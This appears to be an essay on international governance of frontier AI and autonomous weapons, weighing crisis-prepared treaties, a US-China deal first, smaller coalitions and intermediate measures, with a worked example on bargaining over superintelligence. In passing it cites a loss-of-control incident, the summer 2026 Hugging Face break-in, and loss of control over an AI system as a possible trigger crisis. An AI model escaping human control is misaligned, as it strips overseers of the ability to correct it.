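A crisis could change interests faster. Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits won't break the present deadlock, but that governments might act after a financial collapse, a disaster with autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. They note that after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments agreed to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

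The paper recommends having a treaty ready because governments would have little time to write one during an emergency. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to another group of industrial gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before other governments were ready to agree. For AI, states would settle the scope, main obligations and key terms of a treaty in advance. They would write it in modules so they could adapt it to the actual crisis, and rely where possible on existing bodies to enforce it. They could leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until they decided whether to bring it into force.

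The Kigali precedent is less encouraging for willing states than it looks, because the amendment added to a treaty that already had members and institutions, and the United States led the drafting. Frontier AI has no such treaty, and the most detailed draft comes from safety researchers, not governments. For autonomous weapons, governments agreed on the elements that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026. Autonomous weapons therefore have the better draft available. Wilkinson and colleagues do not make this comparison, and their paper appeared before the expert group finished its work.

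They caution that not every crisis produces new rules. They compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The financial crisis led to new banking rules and a Financial Stability Board. The pandemic was larger and killed far more people, yet it produced little durable international machinery, because governments argued about its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. From these cases the paper concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if:

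- nobody can deny what the problem is;
- the harm falls on all the major powers about equally;
- technical experts in the field already have authority;
- the relevant institutions already exist.

Three cases are too few to establish conditions like these, but the war in Ukraine is consistent with the one about equal harm. Drones have killed many people there, and the losses have fallen mainly on the two sides fighting. A crisis can also make states value a technology more, even as they fear it more. The war did not make Russia more willing to accept limits, and several of its neighbours became less enthusiastic about the General Assembly's resolution.

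The same could happen with frontier AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that blames a rival for an AI disaster may respond by building AI faster. A clearly unintended accident that hurt both countries would give much stronger support to an agreement, but no one can choose which crisis comes. The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, a loss of control with no foreign culprit, led to appeals for an institution but no binding limits. However, it did far too little damage to be a fair test of the theory.

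### An agreement between Washington and Beijing first

If the real obstacle is the interests of the leading powers, those powers could agree among themselves first and invite others later. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to start with a coalition of the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. The IAEA's statute likewise could not take effect until several major powers had ratified it.

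One advantage of this approach is that it would remove Russia's veto. Russia did more than any other state to block the weapons mandate in 2026, but it has none of the leading AI companies. A forum that works by universal consensus would let it stop a frontier AI agreement that did not need its participation. Outside such a forum, only the two states that control the technology would keep an effective veto. Geneva therefore gives some support to avoiding universal consensus, but not to the stronger claim that governments can proceed without any powerful state's consent. This conclusion goes beyond what any of these advocates has argued.

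*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason for the two governments to act early. While neither knows which of them will build superintelligence first, each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it does. The paper assumes that a government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

A simple example shows when the bargain is possible. Suppose a government values a share *x* of the future at √*x*, so that each extra slice matters less than the one before. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2. A government that rates its chance of winning at *p* will accept any guaranteed share of at least *p*². If both governments think they have a 50% chance, each will accept a quarter, leaving half to bargain over. If both think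 they have an 80% chance, each wants at least 64%, so no division can satisfy both.

The bargain therefore depends on neither side being too confident, but Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" on chips. The paper adds that the winner will have no incentive to share once it has superintelligence. The promise would need a means of enforcement that still worked against a country with superintelligence, and neither government has one.

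The two governments' 2026 agreement was much more modest. After their September summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, also quoted some experts who thought working groups could keep problems from escalating.

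Bessent then announced on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Review Conference in Geneva was in its last hours that night. The two leaders had apparently settled in one meeting a principle that 128 countries had discussed for years.

The wording is looser than it sounds. Bessent explained that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An officer who orders an offensive is involved in it, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets, and an attack by a single drone is hardly a major operation. Both countries could keep this promise and still build every autonomous weapon they had planned. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither country has explained how the understanding will work.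 The bilateral meeting was quicker than the CCW talks but did not clearly produce more, since the CCW's expert group had already agreed in September that the law requires human judgement and control.

Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said this competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of a promise that requires neither side to give anything up. A shared limit on training would be harder to separate from the competition, because both sides would have to limit the chips they are competing over.

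A middle course would begin with more than two governments but far fewer than 193. In *Do AI summits work?* (2026), Chatham House judged the New Delhi summit too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement and recommended developing solutions in smaller settings, then using large gatherings to spread them. The cluster munitions process grew this way, but its founders could choose members for their commitment to a ban. A small group on frontier AI would have to include at least one government that does not want limits.

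### Between a ban and nothing

Alexander Blanchard, a SIPRI researcher, thinks the debate on autonomous weapons has suffered from a "ban or bust" mentality. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he reports that policymakers are privately weighing many options. They disagree about how restrictive rules should be and whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. Some consider political declarations or guidance on existing law worthwhile, while others fear that a modest result will rule out a better one. Public argument about a treaty hides these differences, so governments may agree on more than they realise, though he accepts that they may also agree on less.

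On the last night in Geneva, Russia refused to negotiate even after the majority had stopped insisting on a binding text, which is partial evidence against the hopeful view. Blanchard could fairly reply that the majority made this concession after years of polarised debate and too late that night for anyone to explore it properly.

He writes only about weapons, but frontier AI has a similar gap between a ban on superintelligence and the voluntary promises companies have made since 2023. Shared incident reports and common safety tests would fall between the two, and willing governments could adopt either without settling whether to prohibit anything. But small steps may take the place of larger ones. States adopted eleven principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, and seven years later they agreed to develop an instrument that might not be binding. Governments that start small on frontier AI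 could guard against this by including in their agreement a date on which they must vote on whether to go further.
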